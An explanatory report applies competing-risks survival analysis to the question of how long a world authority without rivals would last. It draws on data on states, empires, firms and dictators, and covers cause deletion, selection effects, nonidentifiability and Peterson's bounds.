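# Competing Risks and the Survival of Institutions Without Rivals

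## What competing risks are and how they apply to institutions

States, empires and international bodies can end when a neighbour conquers them, their own officers overthrow them, provinces break away, or the government loses the ability to govern. Epidemiologists call dangers like these competing risks, meaning possible causes of one final event, where the first to occur prevents anyone from observing the others. The idea comes from the study of human deaths, and political scientists have since used it to study how governments fall.

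Competing risks bear on how long a single authority would last if it governed the whole world and had no rivals. Most of the state deaths since 1816 counted in *State Death in the International System* (Fazal, 2004) were violent, and nobody could conquer a world authority. One could therefore estimate its failure rate by taking the rate at which states have failed and subtracting conquest's share, but this assumes that the rate of internal failure (a coup, revolt, break-up or collapse without conquest by a rival) would stay the same without rivals. As an illustration, suppose an institution fails at a rate of 1% a year, with conquest contributing 0.7 percentage points and internal failure 0.3. Under that assumption, removing conquest lowers the rate to 0.3% a year.

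This subtraction depends on several assumptions, the first being that the recorded causes of death are the real ones. The records are rough. Kemp (2024), in *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset*, describes the largest collection of state lifespans, which covers more than 440 states over some 5,000 years. An "end" in it can mean total collapse, a new dynasty after a coup, or a change of political form such as Rome's passage from republic to empire, and Kemp has not yet coded the reasons systematically. Even a well-documented conquest may hide an older weakness. Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023), in *The vulnerability of aging states*, treat conquests and coups as proximate causes, and think it equally important to find out what shapes a state's resilience to them. If an invader conquers a state that was already failing, historians record a conquest, even though the state might have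 lasted only another decade without the invasion.

The remaining dangers also have to threaten a world authority about as much as they threaten ordinary states, which are smaller and less varied. Most of the difficulty lies in the last condition, that the internal hazard stays at 0.3 points after the last rival disappears.

### Hazards and how they add up

A hazard is the chance of failing in the next short period, here a year, given survival until then. An empire in its third century still has a hazard for the coming year, even though most empires of its generation are long gone. The survival probability is the chance that an institution founded today still exists at some later date. If the hazard stays constant, the risk of failure over a period is 1 − e^(−hazard × time), a rule that *An Introduction to Competing Risks in Epidemiology* (Sørensen, Horváth-Puhó and Peacock, 2026) gives for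 disease. At 1% a year, the risk over a century is about 63% and the survival probability about 37%.

The flat 1% hazard is a simplification, because the hazard for real states may not be constant. Kemp describes a study by Arbesman of 42 ancient empires, in which an empire was as likely to end at age 20 as at age 200. But Scheffer and colleagues studied hundreds of premodern states and found that the risk rises for the first 200 years and then levels off.

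A cause-specific hazard is the part of the total hazard that belongs to one cause. Sørensen and colleagues use the example of a patient who dies of a heart attack and so can never have a stroke. Until then the patient was at risk of both, but only the heart attack appears in the records. *Competing risks and the clinical community* describes cause-specific hazards as momentary forces, each drawing the patient out of the present state towards a different end.

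New democracies face competing risks. Soldiers can overthrow a democracy, or its own elected leader can dismantle it from inside, which political scientists call an incumbent takeover. If a coup ends a democracy in its fifth year, we can't observe whether its president would have abolished elections in the tenth. Svolik (2014), in *Which Democracies Will Last?*, separated the two kinds of breakdown and found that new democracies consolidate against coups, meaning that the risk undergoes a large and lasting drop at some point in their lives, but not against incumbent takeovers. Combining the two risks would make democracies appear to grow safer while hiding the persistent risk of takeover.

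For the illustrative institution the parts add up like this:

| Cause of failure | Cause-specific hazard, per year | Expected failures in a year among 1,000 such institutions |
|---|---|---|
| Conquest by a rival | 0.7% | 7 |
| Internal failure | 0.3% | 3 |
| All causes | 1.0% | 10 |

The rows can be added because an institution can end only once, so no failure appears in two of them. Because the sum is correct whether or not the causes influence one another, the table cannot show how the second row would change if the first cause were removed.

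The tempting inference uses cause deletion, which means setting one cause's hazard to zero and leaving the others unchanged. *Flexible parametric modelling of cause-specific hazards to estimate cumulative incidence functions*, a methods paper on medical data, says that this kind of calculation describes survival in a hypothetical world with only one cause of death, provided that the causes are independent. In many situations, that is not a reasonable assumption. It also can't be checked directly because, as Columbia Public Health's *Competing Risk Analysis* points out, no dataset can show whether a patient who died of a heart attack would otherwise have died of breast cancer. Poland's history has the same gap. Its neighbours partitioned it out of existence in 1795, so nobody could observe whether it would have failed by itself in the following century.

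There is at least some evidence that freedom from conquest does not make an institution permanent. *Death of international organizations* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2018) found that more than a third of the intergovernmental organisations created since 1815 have died, even though armies do not conquer such bodies in any ordinary sense. The comparison with a world authority is loose, since member states can close or leave an intergovernmental organisation, while the subjects of a world authority might be unable to do either. It would therefore be a mistake to apply the failure rate of these organisations to a world authority.

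### What a singleton is

An institution without rivals is usually called a singleton, a name given to it by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) uses the word for a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". Such an agency could prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and could exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

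The definition does not specify a form of government. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine that no other entity could threaten. Bostrom also allows for a singleton without a government in the usual sense, if everyone came to accept the same values or a single self-enforcing moral code. A world government would not be a singleton if there were independent space colonies within reach of Earth. A singleton could contain a great variety of agents with conflicting goals, as a liberal democracy does.

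This variety limits how much we can learn from the history of states. A world republic could suffer an incumbent takeover and a dictatorship could suffer a palace coup, but a machine has no officer corps to stage one. Bostrom also warns against assuming that every singleton would be as rigid and inefficient as large human bureaucracies.

If a singleton can by definition prevent internal threats, its internal hazard is close to zero and there is nothing left to estimate about its lifespan. Bostrom claims more cautiously that a singleton "might be perpetually stable" if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies let it block internal challenges. It is unclear whether an authority that has outlasted its rivals would have that power and keep it. This report therefore uses "singleton" in a weaker sense, for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top and no rival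 able to challenge it, without assuming that the agency can prevent internal threats.

A singleton's long survival is also good news only if the singleton is a good one. When an ordinary state stagnates or adopts a ruinous economic system, Bostrom notes, other states may overtake it or invade, its people may emigrate, and foreign technology may filter in. A bad singleton would face none of these pressures. Some events counted as failures in a table of hazards rescue the people living under the institution.

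### Why deaths from other causes increase

When one cause of death disappears, deaths from the others usually rise. Eurostat's *Competing cause of death* (2021) describes the remaining causes as competing for the space the removed one leaves. Three processes can produce this rise, and they support different conclusions.

The exposure effect is an increase in deaths from the remaining causes that occurs only because more individuals or institutions live long enough to face them. A patient who survives a heart attack at sixty may die of cancer at eighty, and a principality that escapes annexation may last long enough to have a revolution.

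The selection effect is the rise in the average hazard among survivors when a cause of death is removed and no longer kills the fragile ones early. Vaupel and Yashin (1985), in *Heterogeneity's Ruses*, give the example of paediatricians who save frail children. Those children die at higher rates in later life, so specialists in old age appear to be getting worse results even though nobody's chance of survival has fallen at any age.

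Hazard substitution occurs when the disappearance of one threat to an institution causes a real rise in its other hazards. In Vaupel and Yashin's medical example, a cure for lung cancer leads more people to smoke, which raises their risk of heart disease. A political example would be an army that starts to meddle in government because it no longer has a foreign enemy to watch.

Confusing these effects leads to wrong conclusions. In 2000 the age-adjusted death rate from cancer in the United States was about the same as in the early 1970s, and many people declared President Nixon's war on cancer a failure. Deaths from heart disease had fallen sharply over the same years. Honoré and Lleras-Muney (2006), in *Bounds in Competing Risks Models and the War on Cancer*, argue that the causes of the two diseases are probably related, so the success against heart disease may explain part of the apparent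 failure against cancer.

Only hazard substitution means that the institution itself has become more dangerous to rely on. Under the exposure effect, the illustrative institution still has a 0.3% chance of internal failure each year, but it has more years in which to fail. Under the selection effect, every institution keeps the hazard it had before, and the average changes because the mix of survivors has changed. Vaupel and Yashin (1986), in *Cancer Rates over Age, Time and Place*, show that such an average can mislead. Two causes of death may be independent for each person and still be correlated across the population, because people who are frail in one respect tend to be frail in others.

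Selection matters to an observer who cannot tell a robust institution from a fragile one. Surviving centuries of dangerous neighbours is evidence that a state is robust, and there is no such evidence for a world authority that never had neighbours. This makes the observer less sure which hazard to assign to the authority, but it does not change the hazard itself. Substitution does change it, raising the 0.3 to 0.5 or 0.9. In one of their models, Vaupel and Yashin show that substitution can more than offset the original gain, so that making an activity safer raises total mortality.

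### Which way the internal hazard could move

Three mechanisms could produce substitution in an institution that has lost its last rival. One is complacency. Rivals punish sloppiness, and without them an organisation may let its reserves run down and its skills fade. The forum dialogue *A Brief Chat on World Government* argues that organisations without competitors decline until they are barely competent enough to avoid destroying themselves, and then two simultaneous crises finish them. The dialogue is informal and gives no data on how often this happens. The belief that external danger keeps states strong also appears in the scholarly literature. The political scientist Kristian Skrede Gleditsch, reviewing a book by Lemke on state survival since 1810, mentions arguments that conflict often strengthens states.

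Factional politics is another candidate. In *Will World Government Rot?*, published on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson argues that as outside competition weakens, political processes become freer to focus on internal conflict and rent seeking, the pursuit of income through political favour. A world government would also have to hold together a more diverse population than any state has, which Hanson thinks could even lead to armed rebellion. But he also expects such a government to be freer to suppress dissent and entrench itself, and entrenchment should make internal overthrow less likely.

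The third candidate is stagnation, which Hanson calls rot. Large software systems and legal codes accumulate so many internal dependencies that each change is harder than the last, until the system can hardly adapt. Hanson asks whether a world government would go the same way but leaves the question open. Decline is also distinct from death. In the evidence Hanson cites, older firms grow more slowly, but a firm's risk of dying does not seem to depend on its age.

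Rivals may instead be a cause of internal failure. Hostile neighbours fund rebels, shelter exiles and bribe officers, and the cost of arming against them can ruin a treasury. Rivals can also do damage without hostile intent. Bostrom observes that a more flourishing society abroad may inspire reform or revolution in a bad state. If much of the 0.3 points comes from sources like these, removing the rivals eliminates conquest and also lowers the internal hazard. In a shorter post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson writes that a world government could more easily preserve itself because it has no outside threats, but would command less loyalty for the same reason, since nations often feel united in response to a threat from outside.

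## Calculating survival with one cause of failure removed

Cause deletion gives a baseline for judging whether an institution becomes safer when it loses its rivals. An analyst defines the failure, lists its possible causes, chooses a time scale, estimates a hazard for each cause, sets one hazard to zero and recomputes survival. Most errors occur before the last two steps, which are simple arithmetic.

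### Defining the failure and its causes

Rulers leave power, regimes end and states die at very different rates. *Here today, gone tomorrow?*, by Haywood, Khmaladze and Brownrigg, found that the reigns of Chinese emperors from 221 BCE to 1911 CE ended at a constant rate with a half-life of 10 years, a hazard of about 7% a year. Regimes can be even shorter-lived. In *Cliophysics* (2010), which scores regimes on a scale from full autocracy to full democracy, most of those near the middle changed in some way within five years, which implies a hazard of at least 14% a year. The 168 empires in Ciliberti's *On the Life Cycle of Empires* (2025) survived for 298 years on average, a hazard of about 0.34% a year. Applying the emperors' rate to an empire would overstate its risk of ending about twentyfold.

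The definition also determines how much conquest matters. *Which Way Out?* (Goemans 2008) covers 2,130 national leaders between 1919 and 2003. Of those who left office, 1,319 left under their country's normal rules, 177 died naturally, killed themselves or retired because of illness, and roughly 480 lost power irregularly, mostly through coups, revolts and assassinations. Foreign forces directly removed only 43, or about 2% of those who left. Eliminating foreign removal would therefore barely lengthen the average leader's tenure, even though most of the state deaths in Fazal's count were violent.

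Each failure then needs exactly one cause, which is not always obvious. Goemans found that defeat in war raises a leader's risk of irregular removal. If officers overthrow their president after a lost war, the definitions used here count this as internal failure, because the enemy contributed to the fall but did not carry it out. Lumping the causes together hides information, as it did with Svolik's democracies. Leaders of richer countries face a lower risk of irregular removal, but the effect disappeared when Goemans pooled all the ways of losing office. Splitting the causes finely can also cause problems. When Goemans divided irregular removals into domestic and foreign ones, one of two statistical tests rejected the assumption that the causes were independent.

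### Choosing a clock and estimating the hazards

The clock usually starts at an institution's founding, but it can start later. Suppose a 200-year-old state defeats its last rival and becomes a world authority. Its age at that moment is 200 years if the clock starts at its founding, or zero if the clock starts when its last rival disappears. The choice makes no difference if the hazard is constant, but it could change the estimate a great deal if institutions grow more fragile with age.

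The estimate of a constant hazard is the number of failures divided by the total number of years that all the institutions spent at risk. Institutions that still exist when the study ends, which statisticians call censored, contribute years but no failures. Leaving them out makes lifetimes look too short. In *The mortality of companies*, Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues (2015) analyzed data on more than 25,000 publicly traded North American firms from 1950 to 2009. They estimated a half-life of 7 years when they counted only firms that both appeared and disappeared within the period, and 10 to 12 years when they included the survivors.

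A conquered state is also censored for internal failure, so it contributes its years up to the conquest and none after. The illustrative hazard of 0.3% therefore means three internal failures for every thousand years that institutions existed, including the years of those that later fell to a rival.

### Recomputing survival

In each short interval, the hazard removes a small fraction of the institutions that are still standing. Multiplying the surviving fractions together over many short intervals gives the survival probability:

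S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ Σₖ hₖ(u) du)

Here hₖ(u) is the hazard from cause k at age u. The formula adds the hazards from all causes at each age, accumulates the total from founding to age t, and converts the result into a survival probability. If every hazard is constant, the formula simplifies to S(t) = e^(−(h₁ + h₂ + …)t). To remove a cause, one drops its term from the sum.

For the illustrative institution, with 0.7 points of conquest and 0.3 points of internal failure, the results are as follows.

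| Outcome | Both hazards present | Conquest deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Conquered within 100 years | 44.2% | 0% |
| Failed internally within 100 years | 19.0% | 25.9% |
| Failed from any cause within 100 years | 63.2% | 25.9% |
| Failed from any cause within 500 years | 99.3% | 77.7% |
| Average lifespan | 100 years | 333 years |

Removing conquest as a cause of failure eliminates 70% of the hazard but lowers the risk of failure over a century by only 59%, from 63.2% to 25.9%. Over five centuries the reduction is just 22%, because institutions spared conquest have more time to fail from internal causes. The reduction approaches 70% only over very short periods.

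Removing conquest raises internal failures from 19.0% to 25.9% of institutions, although the internal hazard stays at 0.3% a year. This is the exposure effect. Institutions that are not conquered spend more years at risk of internal failure. With both hazards present, a thousand institutions last a combined total of about 63,200 years in their first century, which gives 190 internal failures. Without conquest, they last about 86,400 years, which gives 259. Of the 442 institutions that rivals would have conquered, about 70 fail internally within the century and the other 370 or so survive it.

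### The break-even multiplier

The same arithmetic shows how badly the internal hazard would have to deteriorate before losing one's rivals became a bad bargain. Let H be the total hazard and p the share of it that disappears. What remains is (1 − p)H. If the remaining hazards then grow by a factor m, the institution is back where it started when m(1 − p)H = H, so the break-even multiplier is

m = 1/(1 − p)

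With p = 0.7, the multiplier is about 3.3, which would raise the internal hazard from 0.3% to the original total of 1%. Any smaller increase leaves a net gain in survival. If the internal hazard doubled to 0.6%, the risk of failure over a century would be 45.1%, compared with 25.9% at 0.3% and 63.2% at 1%.

The multiplier rises steeply with the deleted cause's share of the hazard, from 2 when the share is 50% to 10 at 90% and 20 at 95%. This gives the hopeful view of a world authority some room for error, because if conquest accounted for nearly all state deaths, the internal hazard would have to grow many times over to cancel the gain. The steep rise also makes the multiplier very sensitive to mistakes about causes.

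For firms, the break-even multiplier depends heavily on how disappearances without a specific recorded cause are classified. Mergers and acquisitions, the closest business equivalent of conquest, account for 45.1% of the disappearances that Daepp and colleagues recorded, while bankruptcy and liquidation together account for only 8%. The team found that mergers and other exits each occur at a roughly constant rate, so the formula applies directly and gives a break-even multiplier of 1.8 for a world without mergers. But another 43% of the disappearances are labeled "other" or "unlisted". If mergers were as common among those as among the firms with a specific recorded cause, their share would be 79% and the multiplier 4.8. The uncertainty is probably worse for states, because Kemp has not yet coded the causes of death in the largest dataset.

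### Bernoulli's smallpox calculation

Cause deletion began with smallpox, although John Graunt had already compared causes of death in London's parish records in 1662. *Mathematical epidemiology* describes his comparison as the first approach to a theory of competing risks. Nearly a century later, French intellectuals were arguing about inoculation, in which a doctor infected a healthy person with material from smallpox pustules. Inoculation usually caused a mild illness followed by lifelong immunity, but it sometimes killed. In 1760, the Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli tried to settle the matter by calculating how long people would live if smallpox did not exist (Gosztonyi, 2021, *How history of mathematics can help to face a crisis situation*).

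Bernoulli had a table of how many people survived to each age in the city of Breslau, but nobody had recorded the ages at which smallpox killed. He therefore had to model the missing hazard. He assumed that nobody catches smallpox twice, that each year one in eight of the people who have never had it catch it, and that one in eight of those die. From this he derived the fraction of people alive at age x who have not yet been infected:

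8 / (7e^(x/8) + 1)

By age 16, only about 15% of people have never had smallpox. The yearly risk of dying from it, averaged over everyone of a given age, therefore falls from about 1.6% at birth to 0.24% at 16, even though the risk to a person who has never had the disease is the same at both ages.

Bernoulli's assumptions imply that smallpox caused about one death in thirteen, which matched the records of several European cities. Under those assumptions, everyone who lived long enough caught smallpox, and one in eight patients died of it. Its share of all deaths was lower than one in eight because many children died of something else before catching it.

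When Daniel Bernoulli removed smallpox from his calculation, life expectancy at birth rose from 26 years and 7 months to 29 years and 8 months, a gain of nearly 12%. Smallpox caused a thirteenth of all deaths, so with constant hazards, removing it would have lengthened the average life by only a twelfth, or about 8%. The gain was larger because smallpox mostly killed children, who had the most years to lose. Similarly, if conquest mostly struck young states, removing it would lengthen the average state's life by more than its overall share of failures implies. An overall share such as 70% is therefore enough for an accurate calculation only if the share is similar at every age.

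The mathematician Jean le Rond d'Alembert attacked the calculation that same year, though he too favoured inoculation. He objected that the chances of catching smallpox and of dying from it surely vary with age, and that it was unreasonable to build a model without data on this variation. He also doubted that average life expectancy was the right measure, because a thirty-year-old who is inoculated risks dying within weeks in exchange for years that may come only in old age. As Gosztonyi points out, d'Alembert seems to have overlooked that Bernoulli's three years were an average, which includes children who gain a whole lifetime.

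His complaint about timing still applies to institutions. Removing conquest as a cause of failure raises the average lifespan in the running example from 100 years to 333, but only about 23 of those 233 extra years fall within the first century. For someone who mainly cares about the next hundred years, the drop in the chance of failure during that time, from 63.2% to 25.9%, matters more than the increase in average lifespan.

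### When the remaining hazard rises with age

A constant hazard is the most favourable case for cause deletion, in the sense that an institution saved from conquest is as sound at 300 as it was at 30. Humans are close to the opposite extreme. According to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023), a person's risk of dying doubles roughly every six or seven years. If an institution aged like that, removing 70% of its hazard at every age would add only 10 to 12 years to its lifespan rather than triple it, because the hazard would return to its old level in less than two doublings.

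States seem to fall somewhere between these extremes. As an invented example, suppose the internal hazard rises evenly from 0.1% at founding to 0.6% at age 200 and then stays there, while the hazard of conquest remains 0.7% throughout. Because rivals conquer most institutions fairly young, the internal hazard averages almost exactly 0.3% over the years institutions actually survive. An analyst who measured only average rates would find the same 0.7% and 0.3% as before and have no reason to suspect ageing, even though removing conquest now gives quite different survival estimates.

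| Outcome without conquest | Internal hazard constant at 0.3% | Internal hazard rising from 0.1% to 0.6% |
|---|---|---|
| Failed within 100 years | 25.9% | 20.1% |
| Failed within 500 years | 77.7% | 91.8% |
| Average lifespan | 333 years | 239 years |

If the internal hazard rises with age, the institution does better than the simple calculation predicts for the first 160 years and worse after that. The gain in average lifespan shrinks by about 40%. The break-even multiplier, the factor by which the internal hazard would have to grow to cancel the benefit, also changes with age. Beyond 200 years it is 2.2 rather than 3.3, because conquest makes up only 0.7 of the 1.3 points of total hazard. These differences are not hazard substitution, since the internal hazard at each age is the same with and without rivals, but occur because the institution reaches ages that few of its predecessors reached.

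### Whether states and firms age

The best evidence that states age comes from *The vulnerability of aging states*, which inspired the shape of the hazard in the example above. Luke Kemp, who worked on the study, describes its data in a BBC article, *Why societies grow more fragile and vulnerable to collapse as time passes* (2025). The team used one database of 324 states that existed between 2000 BC and AD 1800 and another of 291 polities, and the two-century rise in risk appeared in both. The pattern remained when the team excluded dynasties, which tend to be short-lived because families quarrel over the succession or fall from power. The team also tried early and late estimates for disputed dates, such as the end of the Byzantine Empire, which historians could place in 1204 or 1453.

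Ciliberti came to the opposite conclusion. With a constant hazard, lifespans follow an exponential distribution, whose standard deviation equals its mean and whose median is about 69% of the mean. The 168 empires fit this pattern well. Their mean lifespan was 298 years, the standard deviation was 310, and the median was 210, against a predicted 207. A formal test found no significant departure from the exponential curve, though Ciliberti notes that this does not prove the curve is right. The test is also lenient because the curve's mean was estimated from the same data, and it could miss a moderate rise in the hazard.

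It is hard to say which study is more accurate. They cover different polities and differ on when one ends and the next begins. Ciliberti's database treats Rome and Byzantium as one empire but every Chinese dynasty as a separate one. Historians have probably also forgotten many states that lasted only a few years. Their absence would make young states look safer than they were, which could produce some of the apparent ageing in the larger study.

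A more serious difficulty for cause deletion is that both studies measure the total hazard, while the calculation requires the internal hazard alone. If old states were merely easier to conquer, removing conquest would also remove the ageing. Ciliberti explains the absence of ageing by proposing that an empire competes with neighbours that keep adapting, so a long life does not make it more secure. An institution with no neighbours would be outside that competition, and its hazard might no longer be independent of age.

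An internal hazard could plausibly rise as an institution's administrative burden grows. Roman, Jayakumar and Wiesner (2026), in *A Generalized Gompertz Law for the Rise and Fall of Empires*, modelled the territory of fourteen empires. In their model, each empire has a constant drive to expand and an administrative burden that grows exponentially, and it shrinks once the burden exceeds the drive. For Britain, the fitted burden grows by about 7% a year. The Colonial Service grew by 5–7% a year, from roughly 1,000 overseas officers around 1900 to nearly 18,000 posts in 1954.

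The model fits the curves well, but it is weak evidence about hazards. It describes how much land an empire holds, not when it ends, and most of its fourteen cases are famous for having risen and fallen. Roman and colleagues also removed some abrupt losses from the data as likely artefacts of record-keeping, including Portugal's loss of 90% of its area between 1820 and 1822. But Portugal did lose Brazil in 1822, and a study of hazards needs to count such sudden losses.

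Marten Scheffer, who led the study of ageing states, said in Resource's *Civilisations have a 200-year average lifespan* (2023) that it was unclear whether present-day states follow the same pattern, since modern technology and international economic cooperation may stabilise them.

Firms provide a cleaner test, because the records are better and there are far more deaths. Daepp and colleagues compared several theories of how a firm's age affects its risk of death. Young firms might be the most fragile because they lack experience and connections, or they might be safe while their starting capital lasts. Old firms might become too rigid as rules accumulate. The data gave some support to an early safe period, since fewer firms disappeared in their first few years than a constant hazard would imply. After that, age made little difference, and the half-life was about a decade in every sector.

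This shows that accumulating rules and routines need not raise an organisation's death rate, at least while it operates in a market. But the study measures survival from the year a firm first reports sales in the stock-market database, so it leaves out firms that failed before reaching the stock market. A declining firm can also sell itself to a healthier one, which a world authority could not do.

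### Rulers who do not age

The same method can remove ageing instead of conquest. The economist Bryan Caplan told the 80,000 Hours podcast that if Stalin's efforts to make himself immortal had succeeded, there was an 80% chance that he would still be ruling Russia. Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, disagreed in the next episode. He had fitted a Cox proportional hazards model, a standard method for estimating how much a factor such as age multiplies a hazard, to a database of political leaders. When he used it to model a world in which authoritarian rulers do not age, they stayed in power only about four years longer than the present average of about twelve.

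Removing ageing would extend dictatorships only slightly, because old age ends relatively few of them. A new dictator has many enemies and a high risk of losing power. The risk falls as the dictator gets rid of competitors, then slowly rises again, partly because of ageing. Most dictators are eventually overthrown by the people around them, and that risk would remain even if dictators didn't age.

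If the hazard is constant, raising the average from twelve years to sixteen means removing a quarter of the hazard, from about 8.3% a year to 6.25%. At the lower rate, Stalin, who died in 1953, would have had less than a 2% chance of lasting another 65 years, to about the time of the podcast. Caplan's 80% requires a hazard of roughly 0.34% a year, about that of an entire empire in Ciliberti's sample. Stalin was far more secure than the average dictator, so Sandberg's average does not refute Caplan, but it does show how exceptional Stalin would have had to be for Caplan's figure to hold.

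The mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt found Sandberg's result only somewhat reassuring, because he was worried about the rare dictator who holds power for a very long time. He argued that if, say, 2% of dictators could work out how to stay in power for a thousand years or more, there would be too little existing data to detect it.

The arithmetic supports Cotton-Barratt. If 98% of unageing dictators lasted 16 years on average and 2% lasted 1,000, the average would be about 36 years, and the 2% would account for more than half of all the time that dictators spent in power. With a hundred dictatorships in the world, one of these 1,000-year dictators would appear about every eight years. Sandberg's data could hardly rule this out, because every dictator so far has aged, and one who achieves an unbreakable hold on power at 45 and dies at 80 is recorded as one more long reign. But Cotton-Barratt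 offered the 2% as a supposition, and the data don't support it either.

Institutions are a better place to look for a special long-lived group, since they have no fixed biological lifespan, but there is little sign of one among Ciliberti's empires. Under a constant hazard, about six of the 168 would be expected to last more than a thousand years, and the five longest-lived all did. Two of them, the Pandyan dynasty in southern India and Elam in Iran, lasted around 2,000 years, compared with an expected 0.2 cases. That might hint at something unusual, but Kemp left Elam out of his dataset because either its dates or its status as a state was too uncertain.

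The evidence that hazards differ is much stronger among firms. Daepp and colleagues calculate that if the world had 100 million firms, each with a hazard of 10% a year, none would reach the age of 200. Yet a number of Japanese and European companies are several centuries old, and the Japanese firm Kongo Gumi lasted from 578 until 2006. Some firms must have a hazard far below that of the average listed company. Roman emperors may have differed in a similar way. *Power laws in the Roman Empire* (2020) fitted a model in which some emperors never face a violent death. This model predicted the fate of emperors who did not die violently better than an earlier model had.

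The effect of such a group on the running example depends almost entirely on the time span. Suppose 2% of institutions have no internal hazard and the rest have the usual 0.3%. While rivals exist, the exceptional ones last 143 years on average before being conquered, and nothing in the record distinguishes them. With conquest removed, including this group barely changes the estimate for the first century, with 25.4% of institutions failing instead of 25.9%. After 2,000 years, about nine in ten of the survivors belong to the exceptional 2%. Cotton-Barratt's objection therefore matters little for a forecast over a century but could dominate one over several thousand years.

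## Telling a real rise in other hazards from a statistical one

The 25.9% chance that an institution without rivals fails within a century rests on the assumption that conquest and internal failure are independent. If fragile states attract both invaders and rebels, or if generals turn on the government once the enemy is gone, the true figure is different. In the 1970s the statistician Anastasios Tsiatis proved that a list of fallen states with the date and cause of each fall, however long, cannot show whether the assumption holds.

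### Why records of deaths cannot show independence

The proof uses potential survival times. It treats each state as having two dates set at its founding. The first is when rivals would conquer it if it could not fail internally, and the second is when it would fail internally if rivals could not conquer it. The state ends on the earlier date. Removing conquest leaves only the internal dates, including the unknown ones of states that rivals conquered first. The two causes are independent if knowing a state's conquest date gives no information about its internal date.

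*A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks* (Tsiatis, 1975) showed that for any record of ages and causes of death, some set of independent causes would produce exactly the same record. Lindqvist's review for engineers, *Competing Risks* (2006), says that there is only one such set and that the statistician David Cox had already noticed the problem for two causes. Because a model with independent causes always fits, a good fit is not evidence that the causes are independent. Tsiatis made this point against researchers who had been pleased that their independent models matched the data.

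The proof works by building the independent model. Let S(t) be the fraction of the population still alive at age t, and let fₖ(t) be the rate at which members of the original population die of cause k at that age. Both come straight from the record. Dividing one by the other gives the cause-specific hazard:

hₖ(t) = fₖ(t) / S(t)

Suppose instead that each cause had exactly this hazard and that the causes were independent. Because these hazards add up to the recorded total, the survival formula in the previous section gives the same S(t). Deaths from cause k occur at the rate hₖ(t) × S(t), which equals fₖ(t). This hypothetical world therefore matches the record at every age and for every cause, no matter how strongly the real causes depended on one another.

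The real and invented worlds can still give very different answers about deletion. Tsiatis illustrated this with two made-up diseases whose potential survival times, t₁ and t₂, have the joint survival function

exp(−0.1t₁ − 0.2t₂ − δt₁t₂)

where δ sets how strongly the diseases are linked. If the first disease were the only danger, its hazard would be a constant 0.1, and 37% of individuals would survive to age 10. But while both diseases are present, the observed hazard of the first is 0.1 + δt. An analyst who assumes independence takes this rising hazard at face value, and with δ = 0.1 calculates that only 0.25% would survive to age 10. With a weaker link of δ = 0.02, the calculation gives 13.5%, which is still far from the truth.

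Assuming independence makes the estimate too pessimistic in this example because individuals who would survive one disease for a long time tend to die early of the other. The estimate would be too optimistic if the same individuals were vulnerable to both diseases.

The 0.3% internal hazard still holds as a description of a world with rivals. *Hazards Constitute Key Quantities for Analyzing, Interpreting and Understanding Time‐to‐Event Data* explains that researchers can estimate a hazard while competing events are removing people from the study, but that the estimate alone does not show what would happen under different conditions. Ordinary survival analysis makes the same independence assumption whenever a subject drops out of the data early. *Non-Independence in Competing Risk Models*, a post on a Harvard social science blog, remarks that few applied papers mention the assumption in that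 setting, and that competing risks only make it more obvious.

The assumption that competing risks are independent is sometimes obviously wrong. Maintenance crews often replace a machine part because it looks worn, so replacement and breakdown are competing risks. Lindqvist notes that compilers of reliability databases commonly treat such risks as independent, which implies that parts would break down at the same rate if crews stopped servicing them.

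### The selection effect in numbers

Suppose that half the states in the running example are robust, with a conquest hazard of 0.2% a year and an internal hazard of 0.1%. The other half are fragile, with hazards of 1.2% and 0.5%. The averages at founding are 0.7% and 0.3%, as before. Each state's hazards stay constant. The table shows what happens to a thousand of these states over time.

| | At founding | After 100 years with conquest | After 100 years without conquest |
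|---|---|---|---|
| Robust states still standing | 500 | 370 | 452 |
| Fragile states still standing | 500 | 91 | 303 |
| Fragile share of survivors | 50% | 20% | 40% |
| Average internal hazard, per year | 0.30% | 0.18% | 0.26% |

After a century, the average internal hazard among surviving states is 45% higher without conquest than with it. The difference arises because conquest removes fragile states from the average, not because any state weakened without it. Someone who compared the two groups of survivors might wrongly conclude that peace had made states decadent.

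These numbers also illustrate Tsiatis's theorem. While rivals exist, this mixture of robust and fragile states produces the same record of deaths as a thousand identical states that all grow safer with age, with the conquest hazard falling from 0.7% to 0.4% over the first century and the internal hazard from 0.3% to 0.18%. An analyst with only that record cannot tell which population produced it. Without conquest, however, 20.9% of the identical states would fail in the first century and 50% within five centuries, compared with 24.4% and 66% of the mixed states.

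A singleton is one institution, so selection among institutions can't raise its hazard from 0.18% to 0.26%. An observer's estimate of the hazard can change, but if the institution's hazards are constant, the estimate can only fall as long as it survives. Suppose a state survives its first century among rivals and then defeats the last of them. There is a 20% chance it is fragile, so the best estimate of its internal hazard is 0.18%. If it lasts another century alone, the chance falls to 14% and the estimate to 0.16%. Surviving that second century among rivals would have been a harder test and would have lowered the estimate to 0.12%.

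A real rise in a singleton's internal hazard would have to come from ageing or from a change in the institution's circumstances, possibly the loss of its rivals, because selection could not cause it.

### Peterson's bounds

Records of deaths cannot show how the causes are related, but they do limit the possible survival rates if only one cause had existed. A draft of Honoré and Lleras-Muney's cancer study gives a simple example. If 15% of people have died of heart disease by the age of 60 and 10% have died of cancer, then between 75% and 90% would have survived to 60 had cancer been the only danger. The 10% would still have died of cancer, and so would anywhere from none to all of the 15% who died of heart disease.

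The statistician Arthur Peterson published the general rule in 1976. For any age t,

F_internal(t) ≤ G_internal(t) ≤ F_all(t)

where F_internal is the fraction of institutions that have failed internally while rivals exist, F_all is the fraction that have failed from any cause, and G_internal is the fraction that would have failed internally if conquest were impossible. For the running example, failure within a century after deletion lies between 19.0% and 63.2%.

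The width of this range comes entirely from the 442 institutions in every thousand that rivals conquer during the century. The lower bound applies if all 442 would otherwise have survived the century, and the upper bound applies if all were about to collapse when rivals conquered them. The 25.9% figure under independence is much nearer the lower bound. Over five centuries the bounds are 30% and 99%, so they exclude very little.

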